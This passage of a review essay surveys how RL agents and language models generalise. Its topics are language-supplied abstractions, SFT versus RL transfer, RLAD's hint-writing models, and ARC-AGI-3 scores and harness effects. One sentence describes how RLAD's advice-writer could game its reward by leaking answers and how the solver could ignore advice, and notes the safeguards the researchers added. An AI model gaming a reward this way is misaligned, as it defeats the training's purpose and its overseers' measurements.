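Jones and colleagues found further signs of this when they plotted their agents' codes in two dimensions. The codes for pictures of the old and new tables formed separate groups when the encoder was trained from scratch, but overlapped with frozen encoders. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the same effect more directly by changing only the irrelevant appearance of a scene. The codes moved mainly along the directions in which they varied most during training. If the policy uses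 those directions to locate objects, it could respond to a new background as if the objects had moved.

But policies can also fail when the encoder is not at fault. Yoon and colleagues gave some agents the true list of objects, so these agents needed no encoder, but they still performed very badly with new colours. Träuble and colleagues also improved transfer by changing only the policy's training, adding a penalty that discouraged the policy from relying on too many inputs.

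The two explanations are hard to separate because a code that changes when a door turns blue is not necessarily faulty. Another task might depend on the colour. If the designer keeps colour in the code for that reason, the policy for a task where colour is irrelevant has to learn to ignore it.

A researcher could narrow down the cause by freezing the encoder and training a new policy in the changed environment. If the new policy also fails, the code has probably lost something the task requires. If it succeeds, the code still contained the information and the old policy could not use it. Srivastava and colleagues measured only success rates, so their results do not show which happened in the repainted houses.

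## Language as a source of abstractions for agents

The sentence "the red key opens the red door" names two objects, a property they share and what one does to the other, while a picture of a room has no outlines around the objects or labels on the properties that matter. Shanahan and Mitchell write that language "pre-packages abstraction" for infants, who hear people divide the world into objects and relations from the start. They ask whether agents could get the same advantage, even in tasks that involve no language.

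### A vocabulary that people have already chosen

Shanahan and Mitchell think language speeds up learning from physical experience. They guess that descriptions push a network towards representations with separate parts for objects and relations. Programmers once wrote such structures by hand for symbolic AI, but here the network would learn them from data.

*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) gives a reason to expect language to supply useful abstractions. People have short expressions for the distinctions they often need, so "left of the circle" is easy to say, while the average colour of five particular pixels is hard to describe. Goodman's idea of entrenchment applies better here than it did to a network with random weights, because text contains the words people have used in past predictions.

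An agent using this vocabulary still has many rules to choose from. "Fetch the red key" is ordinary English, and it is shorter than "fetch the key that matches the door". Language makes grue-like rules less likely, but an agent can learn from language whether colour matters in a particular puzzle only if someone has described that puzzle.

### Searching among descriptions

Andreas and colleagues first trained a network to follow descriptions. Given a picture and the phrase "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", for example, it estimated whether the picture matched. For a new task there was no description, only a few examples, so a second network proposed candidate descriptions and the method kept the one that fitted best:

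w* = argmin_w Σ L(f(x; η, w), y)

Here w is a description, f is the network that applies it, η is the network's weights, and L measures the network's error on an example with input x and correct output y. The weights stay fixed, so learning a new concept means finding a description that gives low error on examples of that concept.

In the first experiment, the model saw four pictures that shared a hidden concept and had to decide whether a fifth belonged with them. In the second, it saw a rule applied to five words and had to apply it to a sixth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the test.

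| Method | Use of descriptions | Pictures | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | None, learns a list of numbers for each task | 59 | 50 |
| Meta | None, learns to generalise directly from the examples | 64 | 62 |
| Meta+Joint | Learns to predict them in pretraining, then drops them | 64 | 59 |
| Latent language | Searches for one that fits the new task | 70 | 76 |

Guessing would score 50 on the pictures. The first two methods were trained on the same collection of tasks, so that training alone doesn't explain the advantage of latent language. Meta+Joint also learned from the descriptions, so using them as an extra training signal wasn't enough.

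Searching among descriptions raised the model's score on the word task's validation set from 66 percent with a single proposed description to 80 percent with a choice of 100. The Meta method, which doesn't use language, also scored 66 percent, but it had no comparable search, so some of the model's advantage may come from the extra computation. Searching among regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, also raised the score, from 60 to 76 percent. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on natural language, although having short, meaningful candidates to search does seem to help.

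The reinforcement learning experiment was a treasure hunt. On each map, the treasure lay at a fixed distance and direction from some landmark, but the agent did not know which landmark or where to dig relative to it. It trained on 250 tasks with human descriptions and expert demonstrations, then was tested on 50 new tasks without either. In each new task it generated 100 descriptions, used 1,000 episodes to find which got the most reward, and then trained the best policy further. It quickly got more reward than an agent that used learned numbers in place of descriptions, and more than one that started from scratch.

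Andreas and colleagues attribute this to better exploration. Random changes to a network's weights mostly produce senseless behaviour, whereas almost any description of a place to dig produces a sensible attempt. The agent still needed many attempts at each new task, so this was not zero-shot transfer. The treasure hunt also had no equivalent of Meta+Joint, so it doesn't show how much of the agent's gain came from searching among descriptions and how much came from the extra information in the human annotations.

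### Explaining which object is the odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used language only to shape what an agent learned. The agent entered a room with four objects and had to pick the one that was unique in some respect. In the 2D version, the objects varied in colour, shape, texture and position. If colour was the relevant feature, one object might be green and the others purple, while the shapes came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The agent had to compare all four objects to find the unique one.

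During training, some agents also had to produce sentences. When an agent was next to an object, it had to describe it, for example as a red horizontally striped triangle in the corner. After choosing an object, it had to state why the choice was right or wrong. A program supplied the correct sentences, and the training adjusted the network to predict them. The agents never received these sentences as input and did not need them in the test.

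Agents that learned to explain chose correctly 91.3 percent of the time in 2D, compared with 61.9 percent for those that did not. In a 3D version, where an agent often had to remember objects it could no longer see, the scores were 92.7 and 29.5 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. In 2D, the agents that did not learn to explain had learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but not shape or texture.

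Several control experiments narrow down the cause:

| Change to the training | Result | Account it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences chosen at random from any room | No benefit | Any extra prediction task would help |
| Rebuilding the picture, without explanations | Shape and texture still not learned | Any extra information would help |
| Explanations as input only | No benefit | Receiving the text is enough |
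| Practice at fetching objects by a named property | No clear benefit | Knowing the properties is enough |
| True sentences about the room, unrelated to the agent's actions | Slower learning | The timing of explanations is irrelevant |

Although some of these comparisons used only two or three training runs per condition, together they make a good case that the content of the explanations mattered. But the scores come from new rooms of the same kind as the training rooms, so they show that explanations helped agents learn the concept but don't test how far it transferred.

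A separate experiment did test a change in distribution. In training, the target was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not tell from the reward which property mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents without explanations chose the uniquely coloured object 55.4 percent of the time. Agents whose training explanations mentioned only shape chose the uniquely shaped object 87.5 percent of the time. The corresponding figures were 95.5 percent for colour and 86.2 percent for texture.

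This is the same problem as in the coin and wall example, but here explanations solved it without any change to the training environment. The explanations identified the feature the teachers had in mind. When the explanations were about texture, the agent learned a different rule from the same rewards.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave agents a magic wand that could change one property of one object. The agents had three trials to find out which property mattered in the current episode, then a final trial without the wand. In the harder version, agents trained with explanations passed the final trial 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 24.6 percent for agents trained without them. The first group had learned a way of experimenting that they could use even when the answer changed between episodes.

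These results don't show that the supervision had to be in language. The agents started with no knowledge of English, so to them "red" was an arbitrary symbol paired with certain pictures. Lampinen and colleagues accept that other targets highlighting the same abstract features would probably work too. Their results support the idea that an agent benefits when someone else chooses its abstractions, and language is a convenient way for people to do this.

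### When the agent is a language model

A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so it doesn't have to learn what "red" means while it learns a task. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) gave language models a written version of the odd-one-out task and tested them on a kind of feature missing from their examples. Adding either explanations or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt substantially improved their average score, and using both was more reliable.

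Developers then train such models further for particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and receives a reward for the correct ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the two methods transfer.

One of their tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24, using each exactly once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these values. A queen and three fours now add up to 24, but a model that still counts the queen as 10 gets 22. In the other task, the model must find a route through real streets from written directions. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such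 as "left".

Chu and colleagues also changed the model's visual input between training and testing. The model was trained with black cards and tested with red ones, or trained to navigate in New York and tested in other cities. All the runs started from a Llama model with 11 billion weights that had already had some SFT, and continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. The table gives the scores as percentages, which for the new directions are the share of single steps that were correct.

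| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New directions, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New directions, streets as pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL did better every time, but the gains varied widely. In the card game with new values, the model still failed about 85 percent of the time, so it generalized only modestly. Even with 91.8 percent accuracy per step, it would complete a ten-step route without mistakes only about 42 percent of the time if mistakes were independent.

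RL also needed some SFT first, because without it the model rambled and no run improved. After far too much SFT, however, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. RL transferred better when the model could revise its answer more times after feedback from a checking program. With up to ten tries, RL improved performance on the text card game under the new rule by about 6 points, compared with 0.5 points with a single try.

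RL probably did better with the new card values because the original model could already follow a rule in its prompt, at least some of the time, and RL damaged this ability less. The reward alone can't explain the result. Every queen was worth 10 during RL too, so a model that ignored the stated rule would have earned just as much.

### How much of the difference comes from the data

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game experiment and tested the model throughout training instead of only at the end. Early in SFT, the model improved with both old and new card values. Its score with the new values then fell while its score with the old ones kept rising. RL recovered much of the loss but rarely exceeded the early peak, and it helped only if the model had first received neither too little nor too much SFT.

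The same pattern appeared in broader mathematical training. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests outside mathematics fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of SFT, and RL brought it back to 54.6. This suggests that RL mostly restored an ability the model had lost during SFT. RL is still useful in practice, because the ordinary training and test losses didn't show when the peak had passed.

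In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the failure to training prompts that never changed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt gave them new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. The success rate of a Qwen model trained with SFT on correct moves fell from 98 percent to zero.

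The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. Success rose back to 93 percent. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues named the moves with random words in each training example. They also tried training on worked reasoning, in which the model learns to write out its thinking before it answers. These are the success rates for the Qwen model:

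| Training | Original puzzles | Moves named by numbers | Moves named by mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves alone | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| The same, with random names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Worked reasoning with random names | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| RL after a little SFT | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

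The model learned from random names to look up each move's name in the prompt, but the random names did not help it plan on larger grids. It needed worked reasoning to do that, which gave it a procedure it could extend to harder puzzles. Variety therefore helped with the features that varied, as it did for agents in CoinRun.

The comparison favours SFT in some ways. The worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL, and they chose which version of each model to report by its average score across the tests. Their RL run with Llama was also weak, solving only 43 percent of the original Sokoban puzzles. In the card game, RL still did better than every kind of SFT when Llama had to use five cards instead of four.

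Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance. In their setup, RL generates eight attempts at each problem, while SFT usually learns from one correct solution. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. SFT transferred less well than RL when it had one solution per problem, but about as well when it had as many attempts as RL (about 138,000), including incorrect ones. The larger training sets covered more of the rare solution methods, and the models used those methods more often on the new tasks.

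Here, too, SFT did best with data that RL had helped to produce. It even overtook RL when trained on a mixture of attempts, 90 percent from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from a larger model. These studies show that a model can learn a transferable skill by imitation, but producing good examples to imitate may still require RL.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance in other domains first fell and then recovered as SFT on long worked solutions continued, nearly the reverse of Jin and colleagues' curve. Low-quality solutions broadly hurt transfer. SFT also improved reasoning but worsened safety behaviour. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT data to try to close the gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images. The original slogan is too simple, because the outcome depends on when the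 two methods are compared and what the training examples contain.

### Training a model to write its own hints

An agent can also produce abstractions in words. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write short advice about a mathematical problem and a second one to solve the problem with that advice. The advice, which they call a reasoning abstraction, can be a technique, a useful fact or a warning about a common mistake.

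One of their problems is to find the probability that a randomly chosen set of divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The first model suggested describing each divisor by its powers of the prime factors. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the set must contain at least one divisor with 3⁴ and at least one with 5². Of the 15 divisors, 12 lack 3⁴, 10 lack 5² and 8 lack both, so 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 of the 32,768 possible sets qualify. The advice turns a confusing question into a simple count without giving any part of the answer.

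The advice-writing model's reward for an abstraction z on problem x is the solver's average success with it:

r(z) = E[Acc(y, y*)], with the solution y drawn from π(· | x, z)

Here π is the solver, y* is the correct answer, and Acc is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the first model could earn a high reward by giving away the answer, so Qu and colleagues used another language model to check for this. The solver could also learn to ignore the advice. To prevent this, they mixed in problems without advice and always gave the solver zero reward on them, so it could increase its reward only by doing better when it had advice.

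The advice-writing model first learned this skill from examples by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, which had summarised what worked and what failed in several attempts at each problem. The solver was a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. For comparison, the researchers trained the same Qwen model with DAPO, an RL method that uses no abstractions. The table shows accuracy on three sets of problems held out from training.

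| Model | AIME 2025, alone | AIME 2025, with advice | Hard DeepScaleR, alone | Hard DeepScaleR, with advice | AMC 2023, alone | AMC 2023, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.8 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 22.1 | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| DAPO | 37.9 | 34.9 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| RLAD | 38.0 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

RLAD with advice had the best score on all three. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 42.5 and DAPO scored 37.9. That is an improvement of 12 percent, smaller than the average improvement of 44 percent that the paper's introduction gives for the same comparison.

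Qu and colleagues also tested whether using the same computation for more attempts would help as much as advice. They compared n² attempts by the DAPO model without advice to n attempts with each of n pieces of advice. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. With n = 16, the success rate on AIME 2025 was 0.71 with advice and 0.65 without. With n = 256, it was 0.87 with advice and 0.82 without. Repeated attempts therefore don't account for the whole benefit, though the two models also had different training.

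The abstractions also helped other solvers. When o4-mini was given abstractions by the much weaker trained model, its accuracy rose from 80.4 to 85.8 percent. In a separate test on 90 ARC puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids, abstractions raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 14 to 18 percent with one attempt and from 24.7 to 33.2 percent with 16 attempts.

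RLAD's written abstractions differ from the broad concepts Shanahan and Mitchell had in mind because the model writes new advice for each problem, and that advice need not apply to any other. The model's ability to find a useful approach is what carries over to unfamiliar problems. RLAD trains this ability by teaching a model to write hints, like the one Gick and Holyoak's students needed from an experimenter before they could find the right approach.

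### When written advice makes a model worse

Abstractions can also lower a model's accuracy. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, the original model's accuracy fell from 86.4 to 78.0 percent when it received abstractions. Even with the best of four abstractions for each problem, it reached only 84.5 percent. The DAPO model also did worse with abstractions on both AIME and AMC. In earlier tests, most pairings of a model that wrote abstractions with a model that solved the problems gave no improvement. Abstractions helped only when they were detailed and came from a strong model, and when the solver was good enough at following instructions.

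Performance on AMC probably fell because the model already had a method that worked for most of those problems, and the advice led it away from that method. RLAD's training removed the drop, so using an abstraction seems to be a separate skill that a model needs to learn.

Advice stored for later tasks can also mislead an agent when the new task differs from the old one. Qu and colleagues mention other work in which language models accumulate experience and reuse it across tasks. Suppose an agent solves a room with a red door and saves the workflow "fetch the red key, then open the door". In a room with a blue door, the words "key" and "door" make this note look relevant, so the agent fetches the red key again, which is the wrong one. Without the note, it might have checked the door's color first.

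A stored workflow is therefore most dangerous just outside its domain of application, where the situation still resembles the one it came from. An average score can hide the harm. If notes help an agent solve 20 tasks in 100 that it would otherwise have failed, but make it fail 12 that it would otherwise have solved, its score still rises by 8 points. To find those 12 tasks, researchers have to run every task with and without the notes. Tests on new websites or applications would be especially informative, because old steps may look relevant there but not work.

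### Abstraction, information or exploration

Text may help an agent by dividing the world in a useful way, by supplying facts about the task that the agent would not otherwise have, or by leading the agent to try better things. The experiments only partly separate these possibilities. In Lampinen and colleagues' test with three confounded features, the explanations clearly added information, since the reward did not favour any one feature. In the treasure hunt, the descriptions gave the agent better places to dig. RLAD's solutions were more varied when they followed different pieces of advice, so the advice may have helped partly by making the solver try more approaches. The equal-computation test had no group with varied but irrelevant advice, which would have shown how much variety alone contributes.

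In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, every agent learned from the same recorded behaviour, so explanations could not help by improving exploration during training. Explanations still helped the agents greatly in the odd-one-out tasks, so better exploration is not the only way that explanations help.

The effect of information is harder to separate from that of abstraction, but the 2D odd-one-out task offers a way. Each object has one of 19 colours, 11 shapes, 6 textures and 4 kinds of position, which makes 5,016 possible combinations. One group of agents could learn to predict four words for each object, one per property, and another group could learn to predict a single code number from 1 to 5,016. Both targets contain the same information, but only the words have parts that recur from one object to another. If the agents with code numbers learned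 the task equally well, the information would be enough. If they did worse, especially with new combinations, it would be good evidence that agents benefit from the way language divides objects into reusable properties.

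## Tests on tasks that agents were not trained for

The odd-one-out rooms, like most of the tests so far, were variations on a task that the agents had already practised. A stricter test uses tasks that neither the agents nor their developers have seen in advance. Researchers built one such test from laboratory experiments on animals, and in 2022 children clearly outperformed the agents on it. Another uses small video games without instructions. The best language models had almost no success on it in March 2026 but achieved near-perfect scores in September.

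### Children and agents in one arena

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena in which a player looks for food. Green fruit earns points and ends the level, while red fruit or a red patch of floor ends it in failure. The player loses points over time, so wandering lowers the score. The arena can contain walls, see-through barriers, ramps, platforms and boxes that the player can push.

The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, tested agents on problems that animals can solve. Developers knew this and received the arena and all its objects for training, but they did not see the 300 test tasks, which had three variations each and were mostly adapted from research on animal cognition. Since the test used only objects that were available in training, the difficulty came from new arrangements of those objects.

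Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, compared 30 of these agents, most of them trained by deep reinforcement learning, with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children did significantly better on most of the tests, including against the two agents that had scored highest in the competition. The difference depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | What the player has to do | Result |
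|---|---|---|
| Basic navigation | Move to the food | About equal |
| Detour | Move away from the food at first to get round a barrier | Children better |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where the food must be by ruling out other places | Children better |
| Object permanence | Search for food that has gone out of sight | Children better |
| Tool use | Use an object to get at the food | Both poor |

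Shanahan and Mitchell wrote their speculative solution for a tool-use task, the one with the green sphere on a pillar. Forty-two percent of the children solved this task, and none of the agents did.

Shanahan and Mitchell acknowledged the main objection to this comparison, that the children had years of physical experience while the agents had experienced only the arena. The results fit this objection well. The children did better than the agents on tasks where everyday experience should help, and about as well on simple navigation, which an agent practises whatever else it is learning. But the results might have been the same if the agents were unable to form general concepts.

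Tool use complicates the objection, because children also have years of practice with tools, yet most failed at the pillar. They may have had the right concept but not recognised that it applied to a box on a screen, just as Gick and Holyoak's students didn't recognise that the fortress story applied to their problem.

The comparison is fairer if the agents also start with a great deal of knowledge. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) used language models that accept images to control the player in Animal-AI. The models completed some of the tasks without any training in the arena, but children still did better. Those models are two years old and far behind current ones.

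### Games without instructions

The best evidence about recent models comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test consisting of hand-made, turn-based games. Chollet co-founded the foundation, and the test follows his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills.

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy so that the player can find out how the game works. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned on earlier ones. For example, the player might learn on one level that a block slides until it hits something and on another that a switch rotates the board, then need to use both to solve a third.

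The designers assume players already know that objects persist and collide, that some shapes are symmetrical and some places are inside others, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. This knowledge overlaps heavily with what Shanahan and Mitchell call foundational common sense. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They therefore test whether a player can recognise basic concepts in an unfamiliar form and combine them, but not where the concepts came from.

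Players don't get far by luck, because the designers accepted a game only if a program that pressed buttons at random for a million steps didn't beat any level after the first.

They also tested whether each game was really different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. This requirement is fairly weak. Suppose each game takes 400 lines to solve, and the two solutions share 300 of those lines. A joint program needs 300 + 100 + 100 = 500 lines, which is 37.5 percent shorter than 800, so the pair passes even though three quarters of one solution carries over to the other.

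The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline, so an agent that gets through by trying everything will score badly. Thinking and writing notes don't count as actions. To set the baseline, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A score of 100 percent means that the agent completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

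People have solved all of the games. When the test was launched in March 2026, the best models scored less than 1 percent.

### How the models of spring 2026 went wrong

In May the scores were still 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their games to explain the low scores.

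Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another made the container pour or dip paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce the pattern in the corner of the screen.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Other runs referred to Tetris, Frogger, Pong, MiniGrid and CoinRun. A slight visual resemblance led the model to adopt a whole theory of the game, which it then wasted actions testing. The models had plenty of concepts available but picked the wrong one, which is what you would expect if surface features trigger retrieval, as Holyoak and Koh think they do in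 people.

A model could win a level with a wrong concept of how the game worked. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions although it had wrongly concluded that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push things, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Its concept fit everything it had experienced so far and failed in the first situation where the right concept would have led to different actions. The CoinRun agents that ran past a coin to reach the wall failed in much the same way.

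The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early, often the wrong one, and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 mentioned more of the right ideas but rarely stuck to one. In a game based on reflection, it named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### The same model with a better memory

A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that passes it each new frame, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The model's weights do not change during play, so anything it learns about the game has to be in the text that the harness gives it at the next step.

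In July 2026, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its makers because it had recently solved an old open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The model wrote out private reasoning before each action, but the harness then discarded it, so at the next step the model had access to only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part.

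OpenAI changed both of these features. It kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and it summarized long histories, which is called compaction, instead of discarding old messages. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

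The same model did much better with a third harness, Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. Then it writes a program that predicts how an action will change them. It checks the predictions against everything that has happened so far and revises the program if they don't match. Once the program works, the model can plan by running it instead of using up actions in the game.

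| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure is slightly inflated. Zeng and colleagues ran the model at a high level of reasoning effort, repeated every game on which it scored below 80 at the maximum level, and kept the better score. The games are also public, so anyone can study them while building a harness. But the same model scored 13 percent with the official harness and 95 percent with another, so it was capable of handling the concepts that the games require, but was unable to form, keep or use them with the official harness.

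Some of the apparent lack of understanding in the failures from May may therefore have been forgetting. ARC Prize concluded that models did not learn from winning a level, but a model had less to learn from if the harness had already deleted its explanation of why it was winning. However, OpenAI examined only its own models, and poor memory would not explain why GPT-5.5 mistook a game about keys for Breakout.

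### GPT-6 Astra

In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to solve nearly all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses on the semi-private set, which the foundation does not publish. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own system for preserving private reasoning and compacting long histories.

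| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the provider adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference to the score. The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent even though a model set to no reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other part of the adapter, probably accounts for much of the improvement. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort, costing about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum.

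The maximum-effort run with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games.

Astra's lower score of 62.7 percent, with the standard harness, was probably still better than a typical member of the public would get. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, because many people fail some levels or take longer than the baseline. The comparison is rough because the two scores are for different sets of games.

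Other companies soon caught up. By 22 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent. The harness still makes a large difference, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that the foundation announced on 4 December:

| Model | Best listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
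| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The order of the models depends on the column. Gemini 4 Argon is almost level with Claude Fable 5.2 in the first and more than 30 points behind in the second. Both harnesses are reasonable tests. One measures how well a model does when it has to decide what to write down, and the other measures how well it does with the memory its makers designed for it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet calls companies' use of their own settings "a potential parity issue" but an acceptable one if everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost.

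### What Astra wrote down

With the standard harness, Astra's notes are visible. It invented an algebra-like shorthand for each game. In a game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colours of the mechanisms. It also wrote `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` to record where to click to shorten one mechanism, rotate the arrangement or lengthen another. In a different game, it tracked its own situation with `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`.

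These notes look a lot like filled slots. "Extend" is a general operation, and the colour and length specify which object to extend and how far. The same operation appears with different objects, so Astra had separated the action from the object it acts on. Shanahan and Mitchell wanted templates to provide this kind of separation, and nobody had built it into the notation.

Most of the published examples, however, are about specific details, such as the coordinates of buttons, which are useful only while the buttons stay where they are. A model also may not rely on what it records in its notes. A researcher could test this by editing the notes between levels, deleting the general rules in some runs and the coordinates in others. If the model needed many more actions without the rules, that would show it had relied on them.

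Astra's programs show reuse more clearly. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It added to its model of the game as the game introduced new elements, writing a second program with combat rules when it had to fight and a third when moving patrols appeared. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

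Astra's scores make it likely that it formed concepts on early levels and applied them later, since the designers intended the later levels to be hard without the earlier ones. The comparison between harnesses is further evidence. With the same model and games, the score fell sharply when the model lost part of its record of earlier steps. But the lost part also contained half-finished plans and the positions of objects, which matter even within a single level.

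A direct test of transfer would start some runs on the game's last level. Suppose a model needs 90 actions there when it has never seen the game, and 30 when it has played all the earlier levels. The 60-action difference would be due to transfer from the earlier levels. If the numbers were about the same, the model would just be good at working out each level from scratch.

### Agents that run without the internet

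When ARC Prize tests a company's model, the company runs it, so every frame of a semi-private game passes through the company's computers. The foundation's annual competition avoids this problem. Entrants must publish their methods and have no internet access during the evaluation, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. They instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download, on limited hardware.

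One of the highest-scoring systems kept its knowledge of each game in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system's agents, which test a hypothesis about the rules with a short series of actions, then record the result. They list confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses, and save scripts that they can run again. The files remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in at once. The system does not train on the test games, and it has no learned strategy for exploring.

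Keeping a list of rejected ideas is a sensible way to prevent what happened to Opus 4.7 in ka59, where the model formed a wrong theory in the first level and kept it through the second. Frieder's system scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, running a compressed version of a 176-billion-parameter Qwen model on one graphics card for nine hours.

The files were not the only reason for the result, and Frieder argues that no single component explains it. The system also included a lot of engineering to make the model run fast enough, and one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained further by reinforcement learning on recorded runs.

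The Duck, an agent by a team called Tufa Labs, had won a prize at the competition's halfway stage in June with a much simpler memory. It kept only its instructions and recent history, continually dropping its oldest messages. OpenAI blamed a similar method for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. According to ARC Prize, the agent wrote code as it played, and Tufa Labs attributed its progress to better underlying models and the use of images rather than to hand-built tools.

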